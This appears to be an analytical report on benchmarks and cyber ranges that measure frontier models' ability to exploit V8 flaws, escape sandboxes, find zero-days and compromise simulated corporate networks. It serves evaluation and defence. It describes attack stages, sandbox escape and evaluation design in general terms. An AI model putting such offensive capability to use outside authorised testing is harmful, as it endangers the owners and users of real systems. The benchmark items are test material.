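*ExploitBench* divides the exploitation of each of its 41 V8 flaws into 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, and has to attack a version of V8 with its usual protections on, including the *sandbox*, which is meant to keep a flaw in V8 from affecting the rest of the program's memory.

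| Stage | What the agent has to do | Capabilities | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Run the code that the fix changed | 2 | A special build records which code ran |
| Trigger | Make the flaw cause a fault | 3 | The grader looks for memory errors and compares the vulnerable and repaired versions |
| Control inside the sandbox | Read and change V8's own data | 4 | The agent's code has to handle random values and objects correctly |
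| Control outside the sandbox | Locate, read and change other memory | 5 | The grader repeats this kind of check outside the sandbox |
| Takeover | Redirect the program and run the attacker's code | 2 | The program has to go to a random address and perform an action that includes a random code |

A program grades each submission, without a person or language model judging the result. It runs the submission three times with different memory layouts, and for the later stages it gives credit only if all three runs succeed. It rejected 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and it would also have rejected a submission with a fixed address copied from a write-up. But the checks can't stop a model from using a method it remembers, and the researchers saw agents use techniques they had presumably learned in training.

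The team tested nine models, giving each three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. They limited turns rather than money or time because models differ greatly in price and speed. They credited a model with reaching a stage if it showed at least one of that stage's capabilities in any of the three runs.

They also used three test *arms*, or versions of the setup. In the main arm, every model used the same simple scaffold. The coaching arm added automatic prompts when a model went 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three-quarters of its turns or tried to stop early. In the third arm, GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The three arms totalled 2,337 runs.

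### Where the models stopped

These are the results from the main arm in May 2026, as numbers of flaws out of 41.

| Model | Reached | Triggered | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
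| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that scored only the first stage would have rated these models about equal. Reaching the vulnerable code was easy because the fix shows where it is. Four models could trigger flaws but rarely or never got further, and another four gained control inside the sandbox but rarely or never got out. Their stalled runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, so the researchers doubt that more turns would have helped much.

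The sandbox was an obstacle even for Mythos Preview, the strongest model, though a much smaller one than for the others. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got out on 21 of them (60%). This was by some way its lowest success rate at any step. It triggered 90% of the flaws it reached, gained control inside the sandbox on 95% of those, and ran its own code on 86% of the flaws where it got out. The researchers describe it as facing no such barrier, but they base this only on the 21 flaws where it had already got out.

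An average over the 16 capabilities doesn't show most of this. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* cites the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Mythos Preview averages 9.90 and GPT-5.5 averages 5.51. Mythos Preview's average is less than twice GPT-5.5's, but it reached the top stage on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 did so on two. The 21 is higher than the 18 in the table because it combines the main and coaching arms, as Cheng and colleagues explain.

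Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini's from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. With coaching, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18. In the Codex arm, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, for which it had completed every step but the last in the main arm. Even in its best arm, GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview, so the scaffold probably doesn't explain the gap.

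It is unclear how independent the Claude results are, because two accounts conflict. Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that the benchmark's researchers verified the results. The benchmark's researchers write that Anthropic provided credits but took no part in the measurements. Either way, the grading was automatic, which left little room for favourable judgement.

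Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits was hard to see on earlier benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests like ExploitBench were therefore needed, but ExploitBench now has the same problem, since GPT-6 Astra has reached the maximum score on it.

### Does the type of flaw stop mattering?

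The eight weaker models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Several of them gained control inside the sandbox through such flaws, but none did so through a flaw in V8's JIT compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while it runs. Mythos Preview reached the top stage on both kinds of flaw. The researchers conclude that the kind of flaw largely stops predicting success once a model is strong enough.

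That may be right, but 18 successes are too few to establish it. Six were WebAssembly flaws, three belonged to what the researchers call the JIT-compiler family, and nine came from a "historical baseline cohort", a name that doesn't identify any type of flaw. The JIT-compiler family is also loosely defined. Its three listed components are Maglev, a compiler; Ignition, V8's interpreter; and explicit resource management, a JavaScript feature. Perhaps only one of the three successes involved a compiler.

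The paper doesn't state how many of the 41 flaws belong to each class. The number of runs in its chart of progress by class suggests that about 15 were WebAssembly flaws and about nine were JIT flaws. If the chart uses the same classes, Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly 40% of the WebAssembly flaws and 33% of the JIT flaws. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 40 percentage points either way, so a large effect of class could easily have gone undetected.

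These attacks also all target the same engine, so each has to get past the same sandbox. A model that knows one way to escape it may be able to reuse that method whatever flaw it started from. Success across several types of flaw could then depend heavily on one skill. That skill would be useful to an attacker, but such success would be poor evidence that the model could exploit a database or a phone.

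Because the model is given the fix, it also doesn't have to find the flaw, and many of the fixes include a test that triggers a basic fault. The type of flaw might matter a great deal when the model has to find it. A model might find one type far more easily than another, yet exploit both equally well once shown them. The result is fair evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't confined to one type of V8 flaw, but weak evidence that type doesn't matter.

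### ExploitGym's three kinds of software

A wider range of targets better tests whether progress is broad. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has one two-hour attempt to turn the input into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret.

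An attempt succeeds only if the agent retrieves the secret through the intended flaw. Without this requirement, a profile could credit an agent with the class of attack on the task's label when it had carried out a different one. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, 157 of them through the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 120 of them through the intended flaw.

Language models classified which attacks counted as successes, and for Mythos Preview the only judge was Claude. Two of the researchers checked 58 attacks by hand and found that Claude had wrongly accepted two of the 28 that used another flaw. At that rate, its errors would have added about five to Mythos Preview's 157 successes, too few to change the comparison.

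The main results, with the adjustable protections turned off, are below.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (1.7%) |
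| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks. The models had one attempt at each task, so a lead of 22 to 12 could be partly luck. Mythos Preview also had extra instructions, and when the team allowed six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks after the first two hours.

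The three strongest models succeeded at nearly the same rate on V8 as on ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit. The models solved fewer V8 tasks, but there were almost three times as many tasks on ordinary programs. The kernel seems to have been harder for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4. Solve rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some flaws may be impossible to exploit and their share may differ between kinds of target. Within V8, models did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by an automated testing service, probably because the automatically found flaws were often less serious.

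Comparing successive models from one developer shows progress more clearly. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the solve rate rose by about six points on ordinary programs, six on V8 and 11 on the kernel. Anthropic's models also improved in all three classes, from 15 successes for Opus 4.6 to 157 for Mythos Preview. That pattern fits Anthropic's account that the skill came from general improvements in its models, but training on all three kinds of software could also explain the pattern.

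### The same targets with protections on

Wang and colleagues then turned on standard protections, such as random memory addresses and V8's sandbox, and gave each model another attempt at the tasks it had already solved. Only three models solved any of these tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 |
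| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 |

The protections clearly helped, but the figures probably exaggerate how much. Some of the original successes were probably luck, and the researchers don't report repeating the tasks with protections off to check how many were. They also didn't retry tasks that a model had first failed. It might have solved some of these on a second attempt, even with the protections on.

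Mythos Preview exploited 38 flaws in V8 with protections off and 17 with them on, while GPT-5.5 dropped from 27 to 3. Getting past V8's protections therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from exploiting an unprotected V8, and GPT-5.5 had much less of it than Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench result is consistent with this, since GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws but got out on only two.

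With protections on, Mythos Preview took over the V8 engine on 44% of ExploitBench's flaws but only 9% of ExploitGym's. ExploitBench supplied the fix and allowed three runs. It also took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so more of them were probably exploitable. Solve rates for "browser flaws" depend heavily on these choices, so evaluators should compare two models only on the same tasks, with the same help and number of attempts.

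## Testing on unfamiliar networks and real software

In the exploitation tests described above, an agent starts with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack. On an unfamiliar network, it isn't given a flaw and has to work out which machines matter, find a way into one, and use what it learns there to reach the next. Evaluators test this on cyber ranges. They also test whether agents can attack commercial products that nobody has deliberately weakened.

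### What a whole attack adds

A CTF player knows that the challenge contains a flaw and that finding the flag completes it, whereas an agent on a network may know only the final goal. The agent therefore has to choose intermediate goals, such as taking control of a particular server. It also has to keep track of what it finds, because a password from the third machine may only be useful on the ninth.

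Success in a long attack depends heavily on recovering from failure. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each step in 95% of tries. If a single failure ends the attack, the agent finishes 0.95³², or about 19%, of its runs. If it notices every failure and tries once more with the same chance of success, it finishes about 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes about 43%. Testing each step separately would give the same score in all three cases. Retries usually help less than this, because an agent that doesn't know how to do a step will probably fail at it again.

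Early agents struggled with longer tasks. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a contest that Hack The Box, a security training company, held in April 2025. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and did about as well on them as 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps. The final challenges were presumably harder in other ways too, so the contest doesn't show how much of the gap was due to length.

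### Choices that shape the result

Two ranges can both simulate a company network and still test quite different skills.

| Choice | Options | Effect on what success means |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A planted path, or none | With a planted path, the agent may only have to recognise a familiar sequence of attacks |
| Defences | Weak settings, automatic protection, or staff who respond | Success against settings alone gives no evidence about staff |
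| Starting access | Outside the network, inside it, or inside with a password | Success gives no evidence about any stage the agent skipped |
| Hints | The final goal only, or advice on where to look | Advice removes some of the need to choose goals |
| Credit | The final goal only, or each step | Credit for steps shows progress but can hide a failure to finish |

A planted path guarantees that a range is solvable and gives the evaluator a list of steps to grade. But the designer has to build it from attacks they already know, and a model may know the same ones. Without a planted path, there is no existing solution for a model to have memorised, so a success is better evidence of transfer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have no way in. Once one model has found a route, other models' failures become more informative.

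Credit for partial progress can also be misleading. On a 32-step range, one model might complete 16 steps in every run, while another completes all 32 in half its runs and no steps in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second can compromise the network. A report should give both the average progress and the number of complete runs. On a range with no planted path, evaluators can't list every step in advance, but they can still give credit for milestones, such as control of a named server.

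An agent's computing budget matters more in a long attack than in a short exercise. AISI has found that raising this budget changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built for the purpose. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, along a planted path of 32 steps. In Cooling Tower, the attacker must first get through ordinary office computers to reach an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

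In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. These results show that a model can link many steps without human help, which the agents in the 2025 contest did poorly. But the evaluators had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access, and the range had no defenders to interrupt it.

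According to the blog post *Security Jujitsu*, AISI published the full attack chains for the ranges, including The Last Ones, knowing that this would shorten their useful life. Mythos Preview appeared within weeks, so it probably hadn't trained on the chains. A model trained later in 2026 might have, which would make its success on The Last Ones weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar network. The same post describes AISI's tests as deliberately basic, with a minimal scaffold and no specialised tools, so the seven models might have done better with more elicitation.

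Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April. It got stuck among the office computers and never reached the industrial section, so the failure gave no evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI could have tested this by starting some runs at the edge of the industrial section. If a model failed from the beginning of the range but succeeded from there, the office network was the obstacle.

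Tech Jacks Solutions, which covers AI news, reports that a model later completed Cooling Tower. It also mentions a 60% success rate on the company network, but treats that figure as unconfirmed. Completing Cooling Tower is more informative than failing it was, because a model must get through both sections to finish.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

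Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three parts (corporate, management and research), each with its own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. According to Help Net Security, its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the computers that monitors for malicious activity.

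The agent starts on a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with security tools. The agent can reach the network but has no password for it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a code computed from the password. AISI gave the models only this goal. Grading is as simple as in a CTF, because it only requires checking whether the agent has the correct hash.

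AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and deliberately planted no route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another publication's summary, reports that this review found no complete route. If so, the models found a route that experts had missed, though the experts were reviewing a design and the models could attack a working network for many hours.

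| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

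The Astra models attacked the network successfully, so Sol's failures can't be due to an impossible task. Sol may still have the necessary skill, because AISI regards these results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolding or a larger budget might have improved Sol's results.

### Did the models do original research?

AISI reported that the two Astra models had "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI described the work this way because the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its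 earlier ranges.

That is good evidence that the models weren't following a memorised solution. AISI had switched off internet access, so they couldn't have looked one up during the test either. But an "original" technique may be one the agent worked out without being given it, or one that is new to the whole field of security. The behaviour AISI describes is strong evidence that the techniques were original in the first sense. Experts would have to compare them with published research to establish the second, since a model can work out by experiment something that a researcher published years ago.

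The contrast with earlier ranges has another possible explanation. Familiar attacks are enough on a weakly defended network with a planted path, so an agent there has little reason to do research. Claude Mythos Preview might have been capable of similar work but never needed to do it. Comparing the Astra models with Sol on Zero Energy avoids this problem because all three were tested on the same network. Evaluators could learn more by reading Sol's transcripts. If Sol also formed sensible hypotheses but ran out of time, the models differ mainly in efficiency. If it kept repeating standard attacks, the Astra models have a skill that Sol lacks.

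A recently trained model could also have recalled flaws in the range's software from its training data, because the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. This could apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November. It is less likely for GPT-6 Astra, whose training data end on 30 April. If the range had all the updates up to the summer, they would have fixed most of the flaws that the model could have read about.

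### What Zero Energy left out

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break into its external machines first. A misconfigured router in the range let them skip this stage by making their traffic appear to come from inside the network. They could then contact protected internal services directly, though they still had no password. AISI describes this position as "assumed compromise", where a test begins as if the attacker had already got in.

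Zero Energy therefore gives little evidence about breaking into a hardened network from outside, just as the early Cooling Tower result gave none about industrial systems. If Sol ran on the same version of the range, the mistake doesn't explain why the Astra models beat it. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models starting from outside and inside it. Running the same model from both positions would show how hard the outer stage is.

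The network's protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated alarms or shut the intruder out. A competent security team would have had plenty of time to act during GPT-6 Astra's median run, which lasted nearly two days, but much less during GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

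Active defence could greatly reduce attackers' success. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own technology, and its figures come from other networks and attackers, so we can't use them to infer what would have happened on Zero Energy. It would be useful to test attackers on the same range with and without such a defender.

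AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well with its simulation software. They include Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal passwords and their hashes from a computer's memory. Attackers often use stolen passwords to move between machines, so turning these protections off may have made the range considerably easier.

The network was small and had no real users. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. The goal was also narrow, because an attacker who wanted to steal research would still have to find the valuable files after taking control and get them out, perhaps undetected.

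All 23 successful runs were on this one network, Zero Energy. They are good evidence that the Astra models can defeat it reliably, but any confidence interval calculated from them applies only to that network. One run on each of ten different networks would measure transfer better than ten more runs on this one.

Even with these limits, Zero Energy is a much better test of transfer than The Last Ones. The models had to find a route that nobody had written down, through defences that stopped an earlier model every time. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability includes a similar condition, that a model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

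### FrontierCyber's real products

A simulated network contains real operating systems, but its designers choose how to connect and configure them. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from Irregular, tests models on current commercial software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that a program or person can verify, such as running a command on a server. Irregular does not plant flaws or tell the model how to reach the objective. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, but it can solve others by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

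GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular describes three of the zero-days Astra found but omits technical details because people may still be using the vulnerable products.

- *A widely used database.* Astra found a memory error and used it to run its own code on the server. The attack worked on several versions of the software, including the latest.
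- *A common browser's JavaScript engine.* Astra again exploited a memory error to run its own code. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would also need a way out of the sandbox.
- *An up-to-date mobile device.* Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It tested the attack on its own data before applying it to the target message.

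These products have little in common and their flaws were unknown, so Astra can't have achieved these results by recalling particular flaws. The results are strong evidence that its skill carries over to unseen software. Like Mythos Preview's OpenBSD flaw, they are weaker evidence that the skill extends to new classes of attack, since memory errors and missing permission checks are familiar problems.

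The browser example also shows that a test on a real product can still be unrealistic. Irregular didn't require the model to escape the sandbox. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in the engine, but the success rate would probably be lower if the model also had to escape.

### The difficulty levels did not work as predicted

Irregular sorted the challenges into four levels by how hard it expected them to be. The models' results didn't follow that order.

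| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply roughly 180 Medium and Hard challenges combined. If they are split about evenly, the margin of error on Astra's nine-point difference is about 14 points, so that difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern, since Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones.

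The challenges may be difficult for people and models in different ways. A person might need weeks to read a large program that a model can search in an hour, while the model might get stuck on awkward hardware that an experienced tester could handle quickly. Difficulty is also unusually hard to predict with real products. If nobody has planted a flaw, a challenge rated Medium may have no solution, and one rated Hard may contain an obvious mistake that everyone overlooked.

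Astra's 39% on Hard is therefore not evidence that its skills carry over further than its 30% on Medium suggests. A challenge can also be hard without being unfamiliar, for example when the program is enormous but the model has seen that type of flaw hundreds of times.

No Elite challenge was solved, which is some evidence of a limit, but the published percentages leave room for fewer than 30 challenges at that level, and some of those might be impossible. Irregular could make the levels more useful by having human experts attempt a sample of challenges from each, then revising the labels before testing the next model.

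### Longer operations in CyScenarioBench

FrontierCyber mainly tests whether a model can attack a particular product. Irregular uses CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios, to test whether a model can carry out an operation with several stages. The model has to plan, adapt to what it finds, and recover when an intermediate step fails.

Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Since it never solved the tenth, its average on the other nine was about 66%. Most of its failures were therefore on scenarios it could sometimes complete, which suggests that its main weakness was reliability.

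Astra never failed Irregular's short Atomic Challenges in network attacks or vulnerability research, so its lower score on long scenarios fits the earlier calculation that small failure rates add up over many steps. But it was weak at evasion even in short challenges, so it may have failed some scenarios because they required evasion. Irregular could tell these explanations apart by recording where each failed attempt stopped. If the failures clustered at evasion, a model better at evasion would do much better, whereas failures spread evenly across the stages would point to a general problem with long tasks.

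### From simulated networks to live ones

A range can be harder or easier to attack than the networks it is meant to represent. Zero Energy had no security team or cloud accounts and lacked some Windows protections, all of which probably made it easier. But it also lacked the old, forgotten systems that attackers often find on company networks, which may have made it harder. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks.

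This is why the NCSC, despite warning against reading too much into the result, considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK business networks on their own. This would be true if even some of those networks were weaker than Zero Energy in the ways that matter. However, the NCSC is relying on expert judgement about the state of British security, which AISI's test did not measure.

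In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations at once. AI agents automated roughly 80 to 90% of the operation. The case shows that attackers could already use agents on live networks, but it doesn't measure what an agent can do alone, because people did the remaining work, which may have included the hardest decisions.

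Evaluators can get better evidence by testing their own networks, since they can't break into other people's. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used models to search its own cloud research platform for faulty settings. Such a test uses a working system, with whatever mistakes its owners have made. However, searching for faulty settings is only part of an attack, and an owner may give the model information that an intruder wouldn't have.

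Evaluators can't calculate a solve rate on a live network because nobody knows how many flaws it has, but they can compare an agent with professional testers on the same network. Suppose the professionals confirm 12 flaws, and an agent with the same access and time reports 20, of which nine are real and six are among the professionals' 12. The agent has found half of the flaws known to the professionals. If it found the other flaws at the same rate, the network has about 18 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both the agent and the professionals tend to find the easy ones. The agent's 11 false reports also matter, since someone has to check them.

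An evaluator could measure transfer from simulation to a live network directly by testing an agent on both a live network, with its owner's agreement, and a simulated copy of it. Suppose the agent takes control of the copy in eight of ten runs but of the live network in only two. The evaluator then adds whatever the copy lacks, one element at a time. If adding a security team reduces the agent's success on the copy to three of ten runs, while adding cloud accounts and old systems changes little, the team probably explains most of the gap.

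Ten runs would give only a rough answer, and even ten would be hard to arrange on a live network. An evaluator can reset a simulated network after each run, but an attack on a live network may change it for the next run, and a security team that has caught an agent once will be watching for it. Live runs could also cause real damage, so the evaluator would need to stop the agent at agreed points. The evaluator would then credit the agent for reaching those points without testing whether it could finish the attack.

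## Ruling out false passes and false failures

A *false failure* is a failure on a task the model could do under better conditions. For example, a model may fail on an unfamiliar network because the evaluator stopped the run too early, rather than because its skill didn't carry over. A *false pass* is a success without the skill under test, such as when the model reaches the goal without the attack the test is supposed to measure. Tests of transfer compare scores on familiar and new tasks, so an error that affects only one set of tasks can hide transfer or create the appearance of it.

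### What can stop a capable model

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | The run ends while the model is still making progress | See whether success is still rising at the limit |
| Poor tools | The model has to do without software that a human tester would use | Repeat some tasks with a fuller set of tools |
| Weak scaffold | The agent loses track of its findings or can't reach the target | Try the same model in a scaffold that someone else built |
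| Refusal | The model declines all or part of the task | Search the transcripts, then retry or use a version that doesn't refuse |
| Broken task | The target doesn't start, or nobody can solve it | Run a reference solution in the same environment |

Suppose a model can solve 70% of the familiar tasks and 70% of the new ones, but refuses half of the new ones. It scores 35% on the new tasks, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals will think half of its skill failed to carry over.

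### How the token budget changes the score

Low token limits used to have little effect on results, because older models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. That changed with models released from about November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

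AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score. In its example, a model that scores 5% with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A single run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a good estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

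McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether ten models had stopped improving by the time they reached AISI's limit. The data covered 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts at each and a cap of 50 million tokens. The researchers calculated each model's growth at the cap:

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

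Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call growth below one point weak, and all ten models exceeded that. But the threshold is low, because each model made 355 attempts and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to pass it. None of the ten had clearly stopped improving, though some may have had little left to gain.

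A fixed token budget matters for transfer because it cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

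AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, that length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If the new tasks take humans longer than the familiar ones, a small token budget alone can make it look as if the model's skills failed to transfer.

An evaluator who has run a model with a large budget can work out its score at any smaller one by counting the tasks it had solved by that point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) treats such comparisons as the most credible, because they use the same model, tasks and transcripts. A run with a small budget can't show how the model would score with a larger one. In that study, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original runs had a low cap, so there was hardly any larger budget to examine.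 An agent that knows its budget may also plan differently when that budget is smaller, and replaying a long run can't reproduce that.

Irregular suggests using *cost per success* to choose a budget. This is the cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of three budgets:

| Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
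|---|---|---|
| $4 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 5 | $20 |
| $30 | 6 | $50 |

AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate what the model can do. In the example, the cheapest successes come at $10 per attempt, but the model succeeds slightly more often at $30. An evaluator measuring the limit of a model's skill should keep raising the budget until the success rate levels off.

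### Tools, scaffolds and effort

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, a 2026 comparison of ten models on NYU CTF Bench, found that agents scored 9.5 percentage points higher in a Kali Linux environment with over 100 security tools than in Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. That is more than the gap between the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%). If one evaluator had tested Claude in Ubuntu and another had tested Gemini in Kali, comparing their results could easily have put the models in the wrong order.

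Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools. According to the study, its scores also partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and programming interface. A model can therefore look weak at hacking because it formats its commands differently from how the scaffold requires.

Evaluators learned from large early underestimates that effort matters. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two of them. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on one type of memory flaw and 24% on another, and Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. The study that introduced InterCode-CTF reported a success rate of up to 40%, and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, later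 reached 92% after five weeks' work.

Petrov and Volkov, also at Palisade, then tried offering prizes to outside teams. In March 2025, they invited AI agents to a Hack The Box competition with 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. They chose the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four was built by a team that spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another by someone who spent 17 hours. The extra work may still have helped, but the contest couldn't show much difference between agents that scored so close to the maximum.

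A second competition that month had 62 challenges of more varied kinds. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 in the first, solved only five. This score is very weak evidence of how far the underlying model's skill extended, because Palisade's scaffold was not built to work with external machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required that, so the agent could properly attempt only about 21. The second competition was probably harder too, since the 500-hour agent also dropped, from 19 of 20 to 20 of 62.

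These results are old and the scores don't indicate how current models perform, but the problem they illustrate remains. Irregular reports that success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late that year, and attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolding. Because the models at each date ran in different scaffolds, the trend doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models.

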